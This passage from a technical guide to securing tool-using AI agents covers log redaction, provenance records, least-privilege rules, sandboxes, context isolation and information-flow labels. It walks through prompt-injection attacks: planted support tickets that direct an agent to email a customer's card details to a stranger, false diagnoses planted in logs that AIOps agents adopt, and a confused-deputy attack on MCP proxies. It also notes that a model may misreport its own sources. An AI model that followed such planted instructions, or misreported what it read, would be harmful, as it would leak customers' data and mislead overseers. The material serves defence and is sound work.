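Even a low redaction error rate adds up in a log. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day with 17 calls each, the average in PrivacyTrace, and one call in ten contains a sensitive value. A redactor that misses 1% of these values leaves 17 readable each day, or about 1,500 after 90 days. The shop can measure its own error rate by creating a fake customer with a distinctive card number, running some tasks, and searching every log for that number.

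### Matching values without revealing them

An investigator often needs to know whether two values are equal, but not what they are. If the address in a `send_email` call matches the one in the customer's record, the email probably went to the right person. Hashes seem ideal for this, because equal texts always have equal hashes and nobody can practically calculate a text from its hash.

Anyone can calculate the hash of a guess, so an attacker with a stolen log can hash every likely value and look for the results in the log. The last four digits of a card have only 10,000 possible values. A full 16-digit card number may have only six unknown digits, because the first six may identify the bank and the last four appear on receipts. Card numbers also include a check digit, which rules out nine in ten combinations and leaves 100,000 candidates. An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in about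 a second. For email addresses, the attacker can use lists from earlier data breaches.

Adding a different random value, or salt, to each record doesn't help. If the salt is in the log, the attacker can include it in the guesses. Equal values would also get different codes, so readers couldn't use the codes to find records that contain the same value.

A keyed hash solves this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The usual method is HMAC:

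$$\text{HMAC}_k(m) = H\big((k \oplus o) \,\|\, H((k \oplus i) \,\|\, m)\big).$$

Here $H$ is an ordinary hash function, $k$ is the key (padded to a fixed length), $m$ is the value, $o$ and $i$ are public constants, $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit, and $\|$ joins two texts. Someone who has the log but not the key can't test guesses about the value. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in audit records.

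Before computing a code, the shop should write each value in a standard form, because `Dana@example.com` and `dana@example.com` would otherwise get different codes. It can also put the value's type in front, so that a card ending in 7731 doesn't seem to match order 7731. The shop should keep the key in a separate service, because a thief who finds it next to the log can go back to guessing the values.

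Keyed hashes hide names but still reveal patterns, such as one customer writing forty times in a week. Because a customer's hash stays the same, it also links their tasks, which helped the attacker in PrivacyTrace. The shop could change the key each month so that tasks can be linked only within that month, but investigators would then need the old keys to match values across months.

Screenshots need different treatment because a hash can't replace an image's contents. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped regions and removing visible personal data before archiving. They estimate that full screenshots for a thousand recorded steps take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

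### Recording where each argument came from

Keyed hashes match only when the complete values are identical. Dana's card digits reached the mail server inside a sentence, so the hash of that sentence doesn't match the hash of the digits. A list of calls shows that `send_email` ran after `lookup_customer`, but not whether the email contained anything from her record.

The application should therefore record which earlier results supplied each argument. This is a provenance record. The simplest way to create one is to search each new argument for values from earlier results, before redaction removes them. In Dana's case, the search would find her email address and the words "Visa ending 4417". It would miss a paraphrase, such as "the card you used last time", and it might produce false matches for short values like 200. A more cautious application could list every earlier result as a possible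 source. That would miss nothing, but after twenty calls it would no longer help an investigator. (A later section covers systems that track sources more strictly and use them to block calls.)

The code around the model should write this record, because the model may misreport what it read. Text from outside can also contain false claims about its origin. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the id of the call that produced it prevented this, because an attacker who writes a ticket can't change which call fetched it.

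Shah and Kathrotia also tested how much such records help. They ran 240 multi-step tasks and deliberately introduced a fault into 120 of them. The faults were of six kinds, including planted instructions with a false origin, a reused approval, and a summary that dropped one of the user's rules. A program then worked backwards through the records to find the step that caused the failure.

| Records available | Correct step found |
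| --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry records of the agent's main events | 10.8% |
| A log of tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without provenance | 48.3% |
| Full records without approvals and saved states | 65.0% |
| Full records without changes made by summaries | 83.3% |

The gap between 16.7% and 98.3% probably overstates how much full records would help an ordinary application. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, and several of the faults occur outside what a tool log covers, such as in the agent's memory. The 16.7% is 20 of the 120 faulty runs, and each kind of fault had 20 runs, so the score may reflect the mix of faults more than the usefulness of tool logs. Comparing versions of the full records with different fields removed is more informative. Removing the provenance fields halved the success rate, more than any other removal did.

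Recording added little overhead. Creating a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second, depending on the kind of step. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte, not counting the full texts in the restricted store. Checks that need a language model add much more overhead.

### One call in three forms

The last call in Dana's trace looks like this to the agent's framework:

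```json
{
  "call_id": "c3",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "dana@example.com",
    "body": "Hello Dana, we charged order 7731 to your Visa ending 4417."
  },
  "result": {"status": "sent"}
}
```

The operator's log could contain the following record instead. The codes are invented and shorter than real ones:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c3",
  "time": "2026-11-24T10:15:07Z",
  "tool": "send_email",
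  "arguments": {
    "to": "email:7b1e90",
    "body": {"stored_at": "restricted/88213", "hash": "e1c4a7"}
  },
  "sources": {
    "to": ["c2.email"],
    "body": ["c1.text", "c2.name", "c2.card"]
  },
  "status": "sent"
}
```

An engineer can see that the call succeeded and that the email contained card details from the customer database. The recipient's address came from the same customer record, so the email went to the person it concerned, but the engineer doesn't learn who that person is.

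The same log would expose the attack from the earlier section, in which a planted ticket contained instructions for the agent to email Dana's record to a stranger. The source of `to` would be `c1.text`, the ticket, and the source of the body would still be `c2`, the customer record. If an email sends customer data to an address taken from a ticket, there is good reason to open the restricted store and read it.

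The hash of the email body should also be keyed. Many of the shop's emails follow a template, so an attacker who knows the template could fill in every possible card ending, hash each version, and compare the results with an unkeyed hash.

Dana's browser receives the third form:

```json
{
  "Action": "Send an email",
  "Recipient": "dana@example.com",
  "Message": "Hello Dana, we charged order 7731 to your Visa ending 4417."
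}
```

This view shows more readable personal data than the operator's log because the data is Dana's own. It leaves out the tool's name, the call id and the sources, which she doesn't need.

### Building the user's view

The server can build this view from a list of permitted fields:

```python
VISIBLE = {
    "send_email": ("Send an email",
                   {"to": "Recipient", "body": "Message"}),
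    "issue_refund": ("Refund an order",
                     {"order_id": "Order", "amount": "Amount"}),
}

def user_view(call):
    action, labels = VISIBLE[call.tool]
    view = {"Action": action}
    for field, label in labels.items():
        view[label] = call.arguments[field]
    return view
```

A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a field added without updating the list stays hidden until a developer decides to show it. The filter also has to cover error messages and any arguments that the framework streams while the model is still writing them. The message about `refunds-db-2` and the manager role could become "This refund needs approval from our staff", with the original text kept in the restricted store.

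A tool call that accesses private data needs a line in the display even if none of its arguments are worth showing. For `lookup_customer`, the shop could display "Read your account, including payment details" whenever `include_payment` is true.

Hiding unknown fields is safe when the user only watches, but it can be dangerous when the user has to approve the call. If the mail server's developer added a `bcc` argument for hidden recipients, the function above would hide it, and an employee could approve an email to Dana that also goes to an attacker. For approvals, the application should refuse any call with an argument that isn't on the list. The list also has to be longer. It should include `override_limit`, which a customer doesn't need to see, because a manager who approves a refund must know that it exceeds the limit.

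The approval screen should show recipients and messages in full. If it cuts off long addresses, `dana@example.com.attacker.net` may look like Dana's.

Even a complete display may not show the user what will happen. Holmwood asked Claude Code to write to a file a sentence containing a semicolon followed by the word "calc". The command shell, PowerShell, treated the semicolon as the end of one command and opened the calculator. Both the network record and the agent's log contained the text of the command, but neither recorded that a second program had started. The trick failed when the model added quotation marks, as it sometimes did. Anthropic closed Holmwood's report as informational because PowerShell is supposed to interpret text this way.

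Holmwood also connected a tool that did nothing but reported success, and the agent's log recorded a successful call. For a tool on someone else's server, the log can prove what the agent requested and what the server returned, but not what the server did.

### When another agent reads the log

Companies increasingly use agents to read logs, find the cause of a fault and repair it. This gives anyone who can cause a log entry a way to reach the agent. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested an attack of this kind. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.) The attack needs no special access:

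1. The attacker sends requests to the target's public website that will fail, such as a request to follow a user who doesn't exist.
2. In place of the user's name, the attacker writes a false diagnosis and a harmful repair. One example blames an outdated web server and recommends an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controls.
3. The website logs the error together with the supposed name.
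4. The number of errors triggers an alert, and the agent starts to investigate.
5. The agent reads the false diagnosis in the log and recommends or carries out the repair.

The researchers used three test applications, two kinds of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. Across 180 trials, the agent adopted the attacker's repair about 90% of the time. In a smaller comparison, planted instructions that told the model to ignore its task never worked, and the agent identified them as malicious in about half of the trials. The false diagnosis succeeded because it helped the agent finish its task. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta also failed to catch it.

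Attackers have long tried to falsify logs, usually by adding characters that make one entry look like two. Programs that enforce a strict log format prevent this, but they don't stop an attacker from logging a false diagnosis, because it is ordinary text in a correctly formatted entry.

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defence that edits the log before the agent reads it, replacing every value that an outsider can control. During set-up, it finds these values by sending a unique marker through all the application's public inputs and searching the logs for it. When the application is running, it replaces a long false diagnosis in the name field with a label like `User#12`, and the same text always gets the same label. None of the earlier attacks succeeded with this defence in place. However, the attackers in this test didn't adapt to the defence, and it can fail if the set-up misses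 an input or if a log entry has no regular structure.

The shop's operator log already has much of this protection. The customer's ticket is in the restricted store, and email addresses appear only as codes, so an agent that checks the log for faults never reads what a customer wrote. If the shop logged everything in full, a malicious ticket that the support agent ignored could still mislead the agent that reads the log a week later. The protection ends if the log-reading agent gets access to the restricted store. A support agent can't be protected this way, because its job requires reading the tickets.

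### Access, retention and legal duties

The engineers who maintain the agent can usually work with the coded log. Only a few investigators should be able to open the restricted store, and the store should record each access. NHI Mgmt Group advises keeping operational logs separate from product analytics, because harmless entries can become sensitive when combined across sessions.

An attacker who takes over the agent may try to remove the evidence, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Shah and Kathrotia also chain the records together. Each record $e_j$ gets a hash that depends on the one before it:

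$$h_j = H(h_{j-1} \,\|\, e_j).$$

Changing or deleting a record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the shop should keep a signed copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

Chaining makes old data harder to delete, since each deletion looks like tampering. If the chain contains only codes and references and the restricted store holds the full texts, the shop can delete those texts after, say, 30 days without breaking the chain. NHI Mgmt Group notes that there is no universal standard for this period and recommends basing it on how long incident response takes. Agents with long-term memory need an exception. If text from a session becomes part of the memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody can trace a bad memory to its source.

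The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a draft list for MCP. Its first entry is mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets, including secrets exposed through logs and debugging traces, according to *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026). Many MCP servers use long-lived keys, so a key in an old log may still work. Doerrfeld's own list includes the opposite mistake of keeping no record of the tools an agent has called.

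Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act doesn't require logs to include the full text of every tool call. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and it still counts keyed hashes of that data as personal data for a company that holds the key.

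The shop's support agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but a company that uses an agent to screen applicants would need to keep its log for six months. It could keep the coded records and their sources that long and delete the applicants' full texts earlier, as long as the remaining records still explain what the agent did.

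## How to separate tools, credentials and contexts

A log can tell the shop where Dana Reyes's card digits went, but only after they have gone. To stop them from going there, the shop has to limit what its agent can reach and combine. It can draw four boundaries, and each one stops different leaks:

| Boundary | What the shop separates | A leak it stops | A leak it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
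| Permissions | The calls a task needs from all other calls | A planted ticket makes the agent email a stranger | The agent puts card digits into an email it may send |
| Credentials | One customer's access from another's | The agent looks up Dana while serving someone else | `format_address` keeps the addresses it needs for its work |
| Execution | A tool's code from the rest of the machine and the network | A local tool searches the disk for passwords | A tool posts a secret on a site it may contact |
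| Context | The text one tool returns from the model that uses another tool | Instructions in a ticket reach the model that reads customer records | One server supplies the planted text, the private data and the way out |

### Giving each task only the calls it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current job requires. Most agents break this principle because they have tools for every job they might do.

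Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply the principle to tool calls. Progent is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can restrict its arguments. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For Dana's question about her card, the rules might look like this in simplified notation:

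```
allow read_ticket      when ticket_id == "T-4821"
allow lookup_customer  when customer_id == "C-207"
allow send_email       when to == "dana@example.com"
```

A planted instruction could still mislead the model, but an email to a stranger would fail, and so would any refund.

Nobody can write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write them. That is easy if the request names everything the task needs. But in the researchers' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and the agent learns only from the email that it will need the messaging service Slack. Progent therefore updates the rules as the task proceeds:

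1. The model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything from outside.
2. After a call, the model may propose new rules based on the result.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked.
4. If they don't, they take effect at once. If they do, they need approval.

If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

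$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The solver compares only the rules, so planted text can't change its verdict even if it has fooled the model that wrote them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks of indirect prompt injection:

| Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
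| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign 70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many user tasks as before. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, so these results represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to 0%. The first set of rules, without any updates, reduced it to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

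*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because a malicious tool result may cause an update that loosens its rules. The solver detects such a change but can't distinguish a harmful expansion from a necessary one, so the protection depends on whoever approves the change.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. An XTHP companion tool, described in the earlier section on malicious tools, might get past the rules in the same way. Progent also can't stop a leak inside a permitted call. The rule for `send_email` above restricts the recipient but not the message, so a similar rule would let the agent include Dana's card digits when it emails the courier about her broken lamp.

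### Binding access to the customer and the tool

Rules that restrict an agent's tool calls are of limited use if the systems behind the tools accept any request. Many applications connect to their database through a shared service account, a single login that can read every record. The database then cannot identify which user a request is for.

With each call, the shop could instead send a short-lived token, a string that proves what its holder may do. A token for Dana would open only record C-207, whichever record the model requested. When an employee tells the agent to work through new tickets, the shop should send a token for the author of each ticket. If it sent the employee's own token, the agent could open every customer's record, and the attack in the planted ticket would work again.

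A token should also be valid for only one server, because otherwise the mail server could use a token it received to access the database. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers to validate the tokens they receive. This binding works only if the system that issues the tokens supports it.

Shared identities cause trouble in proxies too. Guidance from Model Context Protocol describes a "confused deputy" attack on MCP servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed client ID:

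1. A user approves the proxy once, and the outside service stores a cookie that records the consent.
2. An attacker registers their own client with the proxy and sends the user a link.
3. The service recognises the client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The code that grants access goes to the attacker's client.

To prevent this, *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* recommends that the proxy keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and check it before contacting the service.

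Caches can undo this separation. A cache stores the result of a slow call under a key so the application can reuse it. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* gives the example of two customers who each ask for a summary of their latest invoice. If the key is only a hash of the question, the second customer gets the first customer's invoice.

Including the arguments in the key isn't enough. Suppose the shop caches the result of `lookup_customer` under the tool's name and the number C-207. A stranger who gets the agent to request C-207 then receives Dana's record from the cache. The database would have refused, but the application never asked it. The key also needs the identity of the person the agent is serving:

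```python
key = (user_id, tool_name, arguments)
```

The application has to take `user_id` from the login, because the model could fill in another user's ID. Some caches reuse an old answer when a new question is only similar to the original, which makes it more likely that one customer will receive another's answer.

The same post lists other places where customers' data can mix, including the agent's long-term memory, shared search indexes and temporary files in reused sandboxes. It recommends that developers store a unique random string as one customer, run the agent as another, and search the answers, caches and logs for the string. Both customers should be active at once during the test, because some leaks appear only under load. In the post's account of a 2023 ChatGPT leak, a cancelled request left data in a shared connection and the next user of that connection received it, which better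 cache keys would not have prevented.

### Limiting what a tool's code can do

A sandbox is a restricted environment that removes most of the access a local tool inherits from the agent. For example, it can expose a single folder and block all but a few network destinations, so the tool can't search the rest of the disk for passwords. A sandbox doesn't protect data sent to a tool on someone else's server, such as `format_address`, because the tool receives that data in the call itself.

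Even a strict list of allowed destinations doesn't control what the tool sends to them. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, which becomes public with the project. The researchers saw Claude Haiku 4.5 make this mistake. The shop's network filter couldn't have prevented this leak, because the agent has to contact GitHub to do what the user asked.

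Attackers can exploit the same gap. All the steps in Invariant Labs' demonstration took place on GitHub, so a filter that checks only the domain would have allowed them.

Adam and colleagues propose judging each call by its effects, meaning the files it reads or changes and the network connections it makes. A tool's description may leave some of these out. One of their test tools writes a file, as advertised, but also sends usage statistics to an outside service. Their system works as follows:

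1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists every effect it could have.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts separate rules for each call. A further analysis verifies that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that the code doesn't alter the rules.
3. Before a call, the application compares the list of effects with the policy for the current situation.
4. If the policy permits the call, the application sends it together with the rules, such as a ban on writing outside the project folder.

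In the GitHub example, the rules could hide the settings file from the upload command, which would still publish the rest of the project.

The researchers tested three situations, each in a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
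| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is a small demonstration on replayed sessions, and the researchers supplied the correct policy each time. It shows that the system can enforce a good policy, but somebody still has to notice that the settings file contains a key. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and developers must rewrite their tools to use it. For a tool on a remote server, the application would need proof that the server runs the analysed code.

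### Giving each application its own context

The boundaries described so far limit what a misled model can do. Giving each tool a separate context can keep misleading text from reaching the model.

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an assistant on this principle. Each app, such as an email program with its tools, runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model and memory. Spokes can communicate only through a central hub. The parts of the hub and spokes that pass messages are ordinary programs without a language model, so they can't interpret planted text as instructions.

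When a user asks IsolateGPT to email John Doe a report from a cloud drive, the request takes this path:

1. The hub's planner, a language model, decides that the email app should handle the request and that the drive may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file, and the spoke asks the hub for that function. It doesn't learn which apps are installed.
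4. The hub replies with the required format for the request and the expected format of the answer.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format. The hub checks whether it fits the original plan, shows it to the user with a warning if it doesn't, and forwards it if the user agrees.
6. The drive spoke fetches the file, and its answer returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.
7. The email spoke asks the user to confirm before it sends the email.

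Fixed formats let the programs check dates and numbers automatically, but a person has to read free text. Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could also check web addresses without involving the user. That seems risky, because a valid address can contain a stolen birthday, as in the attack on ChatGPT described earlier.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or to steal data. Against a version without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, all with a warning. At most 7.6% could therefore have succeeded, and none would have if the user had refused every request. The study didn't test how real users respond to the warnings, or how often legitimate requests trigger them. Users would learn to click through the warnings if they were often false.

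IsolateGPT answered the test queries as accurately as the version without isolation, but it took longer:

| Type of query | Number | Average time without isolation | With isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

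In the paper's main result, the overhead stayed below 30% for about three quarters of the queries. But 62 of the 103 queries used at most one app and so had little need for isolation. For queries that used several apps, the average time roughly doubled. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Both figures come from an unoptimised prototype that started every spoke afresh, so a finished product could do better.

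IsolateGPT does not address attacks inside a single app. The GitHub demonstration used a single server, so isolating apps from each other would not have helped, and only the confirmation before the final step might have stopped the attack. An attacker can also get a malicious app included in the plan, as Li and colleagues did with a companion tool for taxi fares. ACE, the other isolated design they attacked, could also be led to choose a malicious tool.

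Ordinary multi-agent systems offer a weaker form of this separation. Shi and colleagues tested one with a coordinator and six specialist agents. Without Progent, attacks succeeded slightly less often than against a single agent, but users' tasks also succeeded slightly less often. When Progent's rules were applied to the whole system, more than 95% of the previously successful attacks failed. Separate contexts alone don't keep data private, though, because agents can still leak it in unchecked messages to each other, as AgentLeak showed.

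### Keeping three abilities apart

In 2025, Simon Willison advised against combining the three conditions of the "lethal trifecta" described earlier, because nobody can reliably stop a model from following planted instructions.

Meta turned this into a design rule in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these properties:

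- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should work under human supervision or another reliable check.

The shop's support agent has all three, and the shop could remove any one of them:

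| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What the shop loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted input | Look up accounts and send emails that employees request | The agent can't read tickets |
| Private data | Sort tickets and send general answers | The agent can't tell Dana which card the shop charged |
| Changes and outside contact | Read tickets and accounts, and draft replies | An employee has to send every email |

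Developers may object that this separation removes the reason for having an agent. Dana's question is typical of support work, and to answer it the agent has to read her message, look up her record and send an email. A coding agent that fixes reported bugs likewise has to read the reports, open private code and publish the fix.

Meta's exception for supervised agents addresses part of the objection, but only if the supervision works. An employee who approves a hundred emails a day may stop reading them. The shop could require approval only for unusual cases, such as an email to an address that isn't on the customer's record.

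It could also split the task between two sessions. The first would read the ticket and return only an order number and a topic from a fixed list. A program would check that the order belongs to the ticket's author. The second session, which never sees the ticket, would then look up the record and write the email. This works for "Which card did you charge for order 7731?" but not for a question that fits no topic on the list. If the first session returned a free-text summary instead, the planted instructions could reach the second session in that summary. They could also reach it through memory that both sessions share.

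Many tickets can be handled more simply by letting the agent open only the record of the ticket's author and write only to the address on that record. An attacker who files a ticket then gets their own data back. The agent still has all three properties, but this particular chain no longer leaks anything. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying applications that need strong boundaries than for deciding which applications are safe. It also permits some dangerous applications, such as an agent that reads tickets and issues refunds but has no access to private records. That agent has only two of the properties, yet a planted ticket could make it pay the attacker.

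### Who has to enforce the boundaries under the new MCP

A session in Meta's rule covers everything that one model context takes in. In MCP, the word referred to an optional identifier that linked a client's requests to one server, until the revision of 28 July 2026 removed these identifiers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request is now independent, and the handles described earlier replace sessions.

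The server therefore has to check every request. A shop's basket server can't assume that a caller who presents a basket's handle owns the basket. Random handles are hard to guess, but an attacker could put the handle of their own basket into a ticket. If the agent used that handle, Dana's address might end up in the attacker's order. The server can prevent this by recording which user each handle belongs to and comparing that user with the one in the token.

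The changelog and the security requirements assign some duties explicitly and leave others to developers:

| Party | What the specification requires | What developers have to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Store each credential under the name of its issuer, and never use it with another issuer | A check on whether data from one server may go to another |
| Server | Validate that a token is meant for it | A check that the caller may use this handle and open this record |
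| Gateway | No duty to authorise calls | Rules about arguments, if tool names aren't enough |

Model Context Protocol suggests that gateways authorise calls using the new header that contains the tool's name. This header is enough to enforce a rule that bars customers from calling `issue_refund`, but not to distinguish a lookup of Dana's record from a lookup of someone else's. To do that, the gateway has to read the message body, unless the tool's author has marked the customer number for copying into a header.

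The revision also requires servers to label some responses as public or private, which controls whether a shared intermediary may cache them. A server that offers more tools to managers than to customers should mark its tool list private. The requirement covers lists of tools and prompts and the documents a server offers for reading, but not the results of tool calls, so the shop has to work out how to cache customer records safely.

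Two of the features that the revision marks for removal affect isolation. One, Roots, lets a client tell a server which folders to work in. The changelog recommends passing folders as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration instead. A folder in an argument is only a request from the model, so the sandbox has to enforce the limit. The other feature, Sampling, lets a server ask the host's model to write text, with an option to include context from all connected servers. Developers should now leave that option out, which removes one official way to bypass the separation of contexts.

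Model Context Protocol (2026) also introduced MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply an interactive page for the host to display. The host must run the page in a sandbox, and any action the page initiates goes through the same consent process as a tool call.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. This fairly describes handles but overstates the overall change. Sessions were already optional, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, so many servers had to work without them. Kale also lists the requirement that tokens be bound to one server as a change, although *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates it to June 2025.

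The host's main responsibility has not changed. It is still the only party to the protocol with the whole history, so only the host can apply a rule about what one session may combine.

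## How to check where data came from before a call is allowed

When the shop's agent is about to email someone the last digits of a Visa card, the right decision depends on whose card it is, and the call doesn't contain that information. Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it. The label stays with the data from one call to the next. Ordinary program code checks the labels before a call runs, so planted text that fools the model doesn't change the result of the check.

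The approach is much older than language models. As *SPA* (2026) explains, the rule for secret data follows the Bell–LaPadula model and the rule for untrustworthy data follows the Biba model, both classic computer security designs.

### Labels and rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels:

- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it.
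- The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

When a program or a model combines two values, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read the result. With $i$ for integrity and $S$ for the set of readers, the rule is

$$(i_1, S_1) \sqcup (i_2, S_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; S_1 \cap S_2),$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is trusted only if $i_1$ and $i_2$ both are.

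A language model may use any part of its context, so it is safest to assume that everything it writes draws on everything it has read. Under this assumption, once the model reads one untrusted ticket, all of its later output is untrusted.

Before a call runs, the application can make two checks:

- The reader check passes if every recipient may read the data. If $R$ is the set of recipients, this means $R \subseteq S$.
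- The origin check passes if the model chose the call in a context that contains only trusted data.

A call that only fetches data for the application needs neither the origin check nor the reader check. A refund needs the origin check because it changes something. An email needs the reader check because it sends data out, and the strictest policy requires both checks.

### The planted ticket, call by call

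Suppose the attacker from the earlier section on chained tools is a registered customer who files ticket T-4830. In it, the attacker tells the agent to look up customer C-207, Dana Reyes, and email her record to the attacker. The shop treats tickets as untrusted and lets only their authors and its staff read them. It treats account records as trusted and lets only the customer each record belongs to and its staff read them.

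| Step | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee asks the agent to work through the new tickets | Trusted, readable by everyone | No check needed |
| `read_ticket("T-4830")` | Untrusted, readable by the attacker and staff | Allowed, because it only fetches data |
| `lookup_customer("C-207")` | Untrusted, readable by staff | Allowed, for the same reason |
| `send_email` to the attacker, with Dana's record | Unchanged | Blocked by both checks |

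The attacker may read the ticket and Dana may read her record, but only the staff may read both, so the combined data may go only to the staff. The email fails the reader check because the attacker isn't on the staff. It fails the origin check because the model chose the call after reading an untrusted ticket. Under the strict policy, either failure blocks the call, so one wrong label wouldn't necessarily release the record.

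### A legitimate email that the same rules block

Now the agent reads a ticket from Dana herself, asking which card the shop charged, and looks up her record. The context is then untrusted and readable by Dana and the staff. An email to Dana passes the reader check but fails the origin check, because her ticket is as untrusted as the attacker's. The strict policy therefore blocks the kind of email that the shop built the agent to send.

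The shop has several ways to release it:

- An employee can approve this one call after checking the recipient and the message.
- An employee can read the ticket and endorse it, which changes its label to trusted. The agent can then make all its later calls for this ticket without asking.
- The application can keep the ticket's text away from the model that chooses the calls, so that the context stays trusted. FIDES and CaMeL, described below, both do this.
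- The shop can relax the policy so that an email needs to pass only one of the two checks.

Costa and colleagues tested `send_email` under the relaxed policy. Dana's email would pass, and the attacker's would still fail both checks. But the relaxed policy can fail when the user is the attacker. If a dishonest employee asks the agent to send ten customers' details to a supposed courier, the agent has received only trusted input, so the email passes the origin check and is sent. The strict policy would block it because the courier isn't permitted to read those records.

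That strictness causes trouble when Dana's lamp arrives broken and a real courier needs her address. Labeling each field separately solves this. The shop can add the courier to the readers of `address` and leave `card` readable only by Dana and the staff. An email with just the address then passes the reader check. If the agent pastes in the whole record, the application blocks the email because the courier is not among the readers of the combined text. The same check prevents accidental over-exposure as well as attacks. Separate labels work only if the application can keep the two fields apart. Once the model has read both, everything it writes carries the stricter label, even a message that contains only the address.

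### FIDES tracks labels in the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, solves this with variables. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, the planner (the part of the agent that chooses the next step) stores the data in memory and shows the model only a variable name such as `#read_ticket_0.text#`. The model can do three things with it:

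1. It can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents. The program fills in the value, with its label, just before the call.
2. It can ask a quarantined model about the contents. This second model has no tools, and its answer goes into a new variable.
3. It can open the variable, after which the context takes on the stricter label.

For Dana's ticket, the choice of call depends on what she wants. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a topic from a fixed list, as in the two-session split described in the previous section. A developer may then decide that the topic is safe to act on, even though it comes from an untrusted ticket. The planner receives the topic, looks up the ticket's author and emails the answer.

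Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks and 36 attacks. They report the number of successful attacks rather than a rate. By the benchmark's count, 160 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 3 against FIDES. After the researchers removed misjudged cases by hand, such as calls that the policy had stopped, the counts were 152 and 0. With the variables but without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the model could open a variable and follow instructions inside it.

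The zero result depends on favourable labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the planted text would be. The test shows that the checks work as designed when the labels are right, but a real developer has to guess which fields an attacker can reach.

The price is a large drop in completed tasks:

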